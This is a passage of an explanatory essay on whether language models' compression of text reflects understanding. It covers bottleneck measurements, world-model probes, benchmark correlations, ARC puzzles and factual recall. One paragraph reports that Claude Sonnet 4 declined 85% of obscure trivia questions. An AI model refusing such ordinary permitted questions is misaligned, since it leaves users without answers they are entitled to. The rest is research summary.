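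Across 47 models, this ratio correlated with average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), while information about the output alone did not (r = 0.08). The strongest predictor was how much information a model's states contained about whether people had preferred or rejected an answer (r = 0.76). But people in this dataset often preferred the more correct answer, so the measure may partly reflect a model's ability to recognize correct answers. The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (r = 0.07), and preference information predicted it only moderately (r = 0.39).

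These correlations do not show that compression causes good performance. The 47 models come from six families, so they are not independent tests, and better training data could improve both compression and scores. A more direct test would be to train a model with an added penalty on $I(X;Z)$ and see whether its scores rise.

These measurements also do not establish that the weights are a lossy summary of the training text. They concern what a state keeps of the passage the model is reading. When a state drops a word, the model may still be able to look it up in the state at an earlier position, and the weights have not necessarily lost any facts. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees an optimal bottleneck, and that even the late layers of language models hold rich information that may not be relevant to the prediction.

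### Human categories

People also compress. The word "bird" covers thousands of species and leaves out most of their differences. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. The researchers grouped the items by how close their representations were in each model. Agreement between these groups and the human categories was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

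The models were much worse at capturing typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the closeness of a word to its category name had a correlation of less than 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the words by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better. The first is the information a group keeps about its members. For example, sorting 1,024 words into 32 equal groups keeps 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify a word. The second is the average squared distance between a word and the centre of its group. The models' groups had a lower total than human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep extra detail that helps with flexible reasoning.

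However, the comparison favours the models because the second measure uses distances between representations, and the clustering method chooses groups that keep those distances small. People did not choose their categories that way. The result is good evidence that human categories serve purposes other than compactness, but weaker evidence that models discard more meaning than people do.

The score also did not correlate significantly with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test (r = −0.20). This seems to conflict with Conklin and colleagues' finding, but the two teams measured different things. A model could group nouns loosely and still keep exactly what it needs to predict the next few words. "Compression" inside a model can therefore refer to different quantities, which need not all rise or fall with ability.

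Older methods such as Word2Vec, which learn one fixed representation per word from the words near it, matched human categories about as well as many current models. Simple statistics of text evidently capture much of this structure.

### Boards, maps and word statistics

Researchers usually look for a representation of the world with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from another model's internal states. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that a probe could recover the contents of the board, which the lists never stated. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later recovered the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from language models trained on ordinary text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) discusses these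 findings alongside later evidence that models often fail to track a changing situation over many steps.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and its result also depends on how researchers describe the world. In Othello, simple probes work much better if they label each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for the maps that starts from word counts. Suppose the chance that two words appear near each other depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the times or places they name:

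$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

$P_i$ and $P_j$ are the overall frequencies of the two words, and $C$ is typically larger for small distances. The distance between months is counted around the year, so January is as close to December as to February. A method that summarizes such a table in a few numbers per word describes it with waves. The slowest wave has one cycle per year, and its sine and cosine place the months in a circle. Similar mathematics gives a curve for years and an approximate map for places. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in language models and in word representations trained only on which words occur together in Wikipedia.

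The representations of the months still formed a circle after researchers removed all the information about which months occur together. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so many other words also indicate the season. The circle reflects a real feature of the world, but the model learned it from how people write. Finding a map like this inside a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything beyond a good summary of text, because simple word counts produce one too.

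### Predicting orbits without gravity

Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires a grasp of the underlying process is easier to test when that process is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even over long orbits. They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces and examined its predictions for the rest. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need little data to learn that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

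The model predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

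In Othello, models chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This is optimal under the information bottleneck if the output is only the next move. But two such boards can allow different moves later, so predicting the whole game well requires distinguishing them. The models did retain some information about the board, since pretraining raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

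Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to tokenization. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers and added noise to the inputs in training, which made predictions more stable. The model's internal representation then depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered two descriptions of the motion, where 1 is perfect recovery.

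| Positions visible to the model | Shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, and continued the curve. Given only two positions, it had too little data to fit an ellipse, and its states encoded the force. The model with the long history also predicted better. Accurate prediction therefore does not have to lead to the deepest law, because a description of the orbit can predict as well or better. The ellipse is still a true fact about the world, but it would be of little help with questions about forces.

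### A street map behind wrong turns

In 2024, Vafa and co-authors trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map implied by its routes was full of impossible streets, and the model often went wrong when forced to take a detour. The researchers concluded that it was far from recovering the real map.

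Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the internal states at least 90% of the time. To check that the model used this information, they changed the encoded location partway through a route. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then output the turn that led to the destination from the new location. It never did so without the change, and did so 8% of the time when they used a random location instead. Other parts of the states encoded the direction of the destination. When the team removed that information, the model's turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

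The model made mistakes because it represents 4,516 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its internal space, so a weak signal for one can activate another. This happened most on long routes still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

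Intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, much like the Othello boards. But here the model also had a detailed map, so grouping states by legal moves does not show that a model lacks a representation of the world. The grouping also limited the damage from errors, because a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the right one.

The model with the accurate map was trained on random routes and learned to tell most intersections apart. A model of the same size, trained on nearly shortest routes through the same streets, passed the location test for only 17% of intersections.

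The taxi model nearly meets the standard for a compressed representation of a world, since its states track the taxi's location and its turns depend on them. But its training text accurately recorded movements through one fixed set of streets, so summarizing the text and summarizing the world were the same task. Web text also describes places that do not exist. If Karkada and colleagues are right, a model could form a map of Tolkien's Middle-earth in the same way as a map of England, provided that writers mention neighbouring places together. A case like that of the composer whose birth year most web pages get wrong would be a clearer test, if researchers checked the model's internal states as well as its answer.

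## Whether better compressors reason better

A model can predict orbits very well without learning the law of gravity, so good prediction in one narrow domain doesn't guarantee the most useful kind of understanding. Ordinary text covers far more subjects. If compressing it well takes reasoning, the language models that compress it best should also do best on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

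### A nearly straight line

A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent tested this in 2024 in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, comparing 31 base models on 12 tests. Nineteen were general-purpose models, and the rest specialized in code or mathematics and took only the tests in their field. To avoid text the models might have memorized, the team collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers from 2023, about 100 million characters of each. They measured compression in bits per character.

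Models that used fewer bits per character tended to score higher on the tests. The correlation between average bits per character and average test score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a line. A line fitted to the results predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three fields, the correlation was about −0.95.

Larger models with more training usually compress better and also score higher, so scale could produce this line even if compression had nothing to do with reasoning. *Compression Hacking* (2025) illustrates the problem with a different quantity, the compactness of a model's internal states. Compactness had a correlation of 0.935 with model size. It tracked ability closely within each family of models, but across families its correlation with ability was only 0.445. The 2024 line held across families,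 so size alone probably does not explain it, but the families also differed in training data and computing.

The relation between compression and test scores also depended on matching the text to the test. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, or between knowledge scores and compression of code. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a better fit than either alone. This suggests a narrower reading of the result, in which a model that has learned more mathematics needs fewer bits for mathematics papers and also solves more mathematics problems.

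The team left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the probabilities these models gave to the test questions suggested that they had seen the questions in training. The Qwen models scored above the fitted line. Excluding them is reasonable, but their scores also show that training on test questions can raise a model's score without a matching gain in compression.

### Where the line bends or disappears

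*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with several newer models and found no clear relation between compression and coding ability, partly because base models often failed to present their answers in a usable form. On one test, the software could extract no code from 136 of the answers given by the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model. That number fell to one after the model was briefly trained on 4,995 examples in the right format.

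When every model had this extra training and the tests covered more programming languages and tasks, the relation reappeared as a curve. Bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, and a short stretch looks straight. But Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the exact shape needs testing on other models.

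Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, came closer to holding scale constant by using models that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers. The models all had 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order. Bits per byte on each test's own text correlated only weakly with scores on that test, at −0.30 for school mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two coding tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test. The models were similar in ability, and random variation between training runs accounted for much of the difference in scores, so weak correlations are partly to be expected.

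Schaeffer and Koyejo also identify a more basic reason. If $y$ is the exact text of the right answer, $c$ is the option it stands for, and $F$ is the event that the model responds with one of the listed options at all, then the answer's code length is

$$-\log_2 P(y) = -\log_2 P(F) - \log_2 P(c \mid F) - \log_2 P(y \mid c, F)$$

The bits a model needs to encode the right answer cover using the expected format, choosing the right option and wording it. Only the choice affects accuracy on a multiple-choice test. One model might give the listed options a total probability of 1%, with 60% of that on the right one. It needs 7.4 bits to encode the right answer and chooses correctly. Another might give the options a total of 50%, with 30% of that on the right one and a larger share on a wrong one. It needs only 2.7 bits but chooses incorrectly.

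In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the format term. Even untrained models differ in bits per byte. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, bits per byte for the answer letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on vocabulary size, while accuracy stayed the same. This effect may be present in any comparison of models with different tokenizers, including the one from 2024 and *Information Capacity* (2025), which takes the correlation as its premise and rates models by how much they compress text relative to the computation they use.

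In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared language models with a miniature version of Solomonoff's predictor. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple machine and gave shorter programs more weight, which let them calculate the ideal predictions exactly. The language models received examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict its next output.

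The best models answered 92% of the questions correctly, and accuracy rose with scale. But in 45 of the 46 cases where Ozelim and Zenil could read a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the ideal compressor's than the probabilities of someone pressing keys at random, and larger models were no closer. The prompts did not describe the machine or its preference for short programs, so a model could reasonably have started from other assumptions. Still, the models often found the right answer without predicting as the ideal compressor would.

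### Compressing one puzzle at a time

A correlation cannot show that shorter descriptions produce reasoning. A more direct test is to build a system that only shortens descriptions and see whether it solves problems. Liao and Gu (2025) ran this test in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* with CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network for Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, then one input grid without its output.

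CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle and sees no other data. The network turns an array of random numbers into a complete puzzle, including the missing grid. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of those numbers to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the input numbers, whose distribution has mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$, to a receiver who expects standard random noise. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output to match the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to either term. The system's answer is the grid that the network produces there from its short description of the rest.

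In one puzzle, the rule is to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, only 4 of the 18 parts of the input still carried information. They encoded the positions of the lines between boxes and the colour for each direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set, with 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes, per puzzle. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75% of the same puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC solved about 4%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the contest.

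It's hard to say how much of this success comes from compression. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. The description length also leaves out the weights, because they take the same space whatever their values. At 32 bits each, they would take 2.4 million bits, whereas even the largest ARC grid, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, takes about 3,000. The network could therefore store details of the puzzle in its weights without lengthening the measured description.

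Other small systems based on similar ideas have since done better. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained from scratch on all the available puzzles, with the test answers hidden. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress each puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the contest that ended in December 2026.

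| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | about 4% |
| Small transformer (Vakde) | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot (Case and Danger) | | 13.33% |
| 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch | | 35.69% |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 87.5% | |
| Best contest entry, December 2026 | | 91.25% |

The figures come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some private, so small differences between them mean little. But CompressARC is far behind current systems. A brute-force search through possible rules, which also used no training data, had already solved 40% of a private ARC-AGI-1 set. CompressARC shows that minimizing description length can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without pretraining, but it doesn't show that stronger systems work this way.

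### What post-training changes

The 2024 team excluded fine-tuned models because these models no longer predict arbitrary text and so are "no longer general-purpose compressors". Today's reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than better compression.

Compressing human writing well and reasoning well can conflict as goals. Suppose mathematicians use two equally good proofs of a theorem equally often. A base model that gives each a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit to encode which one an author chose. If reinforcement learning makes the model favour one proof 99% of the time, it still earns full reward, but it now needs an average of 3.3 bits to encode an author's choice. It compresses human writing less well, although its mathematics is no worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a related effect. The model's confidence on multiple-choice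 questions closely matched how often it was right before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards.

A small change in probabilities can also change test scores a lot. If a base model solves a problem in one of every 16 attempts, the smallest change that makes it succeed every time has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits from the original. The new model samples only the successful solutions, in the same proportions as before. A full written solution may take hundreds of bits to encode, so the loss on ordinary text barely shows whether a model has been changed in this way.

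We can also put an upper limit on how much information such training adds. If two people share the base model, the problems, the training program and its random seed, one can send the other the trained model as a list of rewards. When each attempt is marked only right or wrong, the list takes at most 1 bit per attempt. Ten million attempts therefore add at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, however large the model is. The corresponding limit for base training is roughly the compressed size of the training text, which was about 2.3 terabytes for Olmo 3 7B. The much smaller limit for training on rewards is consistent with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' finding that very short programs can get strong performance from post-trained models.

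Compression may therefore still matter indirectly for reasoning models. A base model that has learned more from text may succeed more often before reinforcement learning begins, giving the training more successes to reward. The 2024 paper mentions early evidence that a base model's compression predicts the mathematics scores of its fine-tuned versions, though only for Llama models. A stronger test would apply the same post-training to base models of equal size but different loss.

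### Measuring whole systems in bits

The software around a model, or harness, can change its score as much as training does. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense material that no longer fit in its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness as 62.7%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

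The weights are the same in both cases, so the model compresses ordinary text equally well, and that ability cannot explain the difference in scores. Compression may still play a part in how a harness helps. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. A program that reproduces all the observations is a compressed description of them, though the system also had to choose informative moves and search for a plan.

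Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring the whole system in bits. A sender and a receiver share the task description, the model, its tools and a limit on computing. The sender transmits only what the receiver's system still needs to produce an acceptable result. If $L$ is the length of that message, the value of a component $g$, such as a search tool, is the average number of bits it saves:

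$$\Delta_g = \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{without } g}] - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{with } g}]$$

The sender uses arithmetic coding when the receiver needs one exact text. If many results would do, the sender can instead run the system with different random seeds until one produces an acceptable result, then send that seed's number. Identifying one of 32 seeds takes 5 bits. If none of them works, the sender falls back on arithmetic coding. The sender uses 1 extra bit to indicate the method.

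| Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text, for reversed Wikipedia | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| List of legal moves, for chess games | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Similar proteins as templates, for gaps in a sequence | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Relevant documents, for factual questions | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

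This measure can detect progress that success rates miss. If a component raises the chance of solving a problem from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$, a few attempts will almost certainly all fail either way, but the code gets 90 bits shorter. Qin and Zhang also found that extra search shortened the message. When the sender tried 64 summaries of a short story instead of one, the average length fell from 292.1 to 127.5 bits, and most of that reduction came from the first eight.

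In other cases the number of bits mostly reflects the success rate. In one experiment, the system had to produce proteins of a given family, and feedback from a checking program reduced the average message from 403 to 28 bits. A success took only about 6 bits, so each failure must have taken more than 1,000. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from the failure rate falling from 32% to 2%.

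The measure also doesn't count anything the sender and receiver share, so a system with a database of the answers would get very short codes without reasoning. The Hutter Prize closes this loophole by counting the size of the program. Qin and Zhang accept that code length is always relative to a particular system and budget. Their experiments are small, and none tests whether a system with shorter codes is better at long chains of reasoning.

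### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because a new proof cannot have been in the training text. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

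The proof shows that a language model can do more than return blurred versions of its training text, which rules out the simplest account of it as a lossy copy. But that text did contain a great deal of number theory, many proof methods and a large library of Lean code. A compression account can explain why a model would learn these in a reusable form, because, as Hinton argues, storing a shared idea once saves space.

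Better prediction can also make a search feasible. If each attempt has probability $P$ of producing a proof that the checker accepts, a model needs about $1/P$ attempts on average, or $2^L$, where $L = -\log_2 P$ is the code length in bits. If a proof requires 500 correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right with probability 1/2 would need $2^{500}$ attempts, which is infeasible. At 97% per decision, the code length falls from 500 bits to 22, and about 4 million attempts would be enough.

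But code length does not determine how hard the search is. If the weaker model could check each decision before moving on, it would need about two tries per decision, or 1,000 in all, even though its probabilities had not changed. In real mathematics, such checks are only partial, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the goal. How a system divides up a problem, tests partial results and abandons bad ideas can therefore matter as much as the model's predictions. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) in Live Science. For the Riemann hypothesis, some of the guidance came from Levent Alpöge, who said he steered the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent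 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it captures even less of the difficulty of discovering a proof. A short program could list all possible texts in order, run the Lean checker on each, and print the first valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof therefore has almost no complexity beyond that of the conjecture and the checker, although the program would take far too long to run.

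The short version of the proof came after the discovery, so its history doesn't suggest that looking for a short description led to it either. The first version ran to 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, followed five days later, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

A shorter description can be harder to reason with. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Nicod's axiom, a single formula from which one can derive all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It is more compact than the usual sets of axioms, but it is much harder to understand and makes ordinary arguments longer. Minimizing the total description length would count those longer arguments, but the best balance between short axioms and short arguments depends on which arguments people will want to make,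 which is hard to know before solving the problem.

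## Which facts released models lose

A model cannot deduce some facts, such as the year a small-town museum opened, from anything else it has stored. Without a search tool, it must retrieve the year from its weights or guess. Questions about such facts are therefore a good way to find out what a released model has lost, though a wrong answer may also mean that the model stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

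### Common facts and rare ones

Models know common facts much better than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in training datasets that were relevant to trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

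People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on those questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the model had learned the answers from them. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, the team estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare facts.

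*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject was. On the 4,000 least popular of PopQA's 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. These scores may overstate what the models had stored, because some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for the colour of many things.

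### Why a founding year takes up space

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI distinguishes facts of this kind from skills. If an institution could have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits. General knowledge of history may narrow the range, but it does not pick out the year. A hundred million unrelated founding years therefore take about 900 million bits, however good the training is. Better training can reduce the space taken up by a skill such as arithmetic, because a short procedure can replace a long table of answers, as it can for the digits of π.

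Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The harder tiers ask, among other things, for the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Six models of increasing ability set the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for instance, if the third model answered it and the second did not, and tier 7 holds the questions that defeated all six. After removing ambiguous questions, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line to their scores:

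$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.91$), but it gives only a rough estimate of a model's size from its score. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

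Some of these models use only part of their network for each token. Among them, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better ($R^2 = 0.67$) than the number active for each token ($R^2 = 0.41$), as one would expect if facts are spread across the whole network. But *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), which examined the first version of Li's paper, found that this gap was partly an artefact of the narrow range of active counts. Size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 with total parameters and 1.7 with active ones, a much smaller difference.

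Li also tested whether newer models hold more facts for their size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Newer models are therefore much better at reasoning than older ones of the same size, but they don't seem to hold more obscure facts.

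This result held in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, but the size estimates for closed models did not. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised paper gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

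The lack of progress over time is what we would expect if models of a given size run out of room for facts, but it doesn't prove that they do. Li's analysis leaves out how much text each model trained on and how often that text stated each fact. How often a fact is stated clearly matters. For the most prominent entities in the test, models got 73% of questions about names right and 47% of questions about years. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Most pages that mention a famous bridge give its name but not the year it opened, so its fame helps models much less with the year.

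Li's revised scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. If newer open models also decline more often, the scoring could hide a gain in knowledge. However, Li's first version, which penalized wrong answers more than refusals, showed no gain over time either.

### Stored facts that models cannot recall

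Li's questions give a model no help beyond what it needs to identify the subject. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models could produce a fact when the prompt recreated the setting in which they had probably learned it. It used 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One prompt gave the paragraph up to where the fact appears, for example "The band was formed by three former members of Friends Again along with bassist", for the model to continue. A second prompt gave the same context and ended with a question. Each model answered every prompt eight times without thinking, meaning that it wrote no intermediate text before the answer. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt were right.

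The test for counting a fact as known was harder. The model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, without the paragraph. Two questions followed the order of the article ("Who was the bassist?") and two reversed it ("Which band?"). The table shows results for some of the 13 models, as shares of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
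|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The two strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking they failed to recall 26–34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when tested only on questions that followed the article's order, so the requirement to also answer reversed questions accounts for about half of its gap.

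The paragraph may have helped the models guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts that a reader could not work out from the preceding text. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed the test on only 14% of them, so the paragraphs do not simply reveal the answers. But this is weak evidence about the strongest models, which are much better at using clues. A model that knows a lot about Scottish musicians might narrow down the bassist without having stored who founded the band. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training ended would show how often it can guess, because it could not have stored those facts.

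Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When answering without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed fifth and 63% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of $10^{18}$ parameters now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia, since no existing model is close to that size.

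Reversed questions were also harder for nearly all the models, but the difference mostly disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model given "Love and Money" as an option could also recognize the right answer from the forward fact, that this band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, without having stored a link from the bassist to the band.

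The paper also argues that making a model larger increases what it encodes but does not necessarily improve recall, though recall appears to improve too in its own results. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% for the 4B model and 47% for the 27B model. Li's line may therefore reflect better recall in larger models as well as more storage.

### How thinking helps

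Thinking let the models trained for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed articles and 11 points for the most-viewed.

In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026, *Thinking to Recall*) found two reasons why thinking helps with questions that involve no steps of reasoning. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's own reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a checked subset of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Much longer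 filler lowered accuracy again.

The second reason is that stating related facts helps the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The team then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model answered more questions correctly with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

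This also means an invented fact can lead the model to a wrong answer. The final answer was right 41% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Developers can train models to recall facts better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for correctly answering trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The simplest explanation is that the model had stored many of the TriviaQA answers but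 few of the SimpleQA answers, though the training questions were also more similar to the TriviaQA test questions than to those in SimpleQA.

### Lost facts and failed recall

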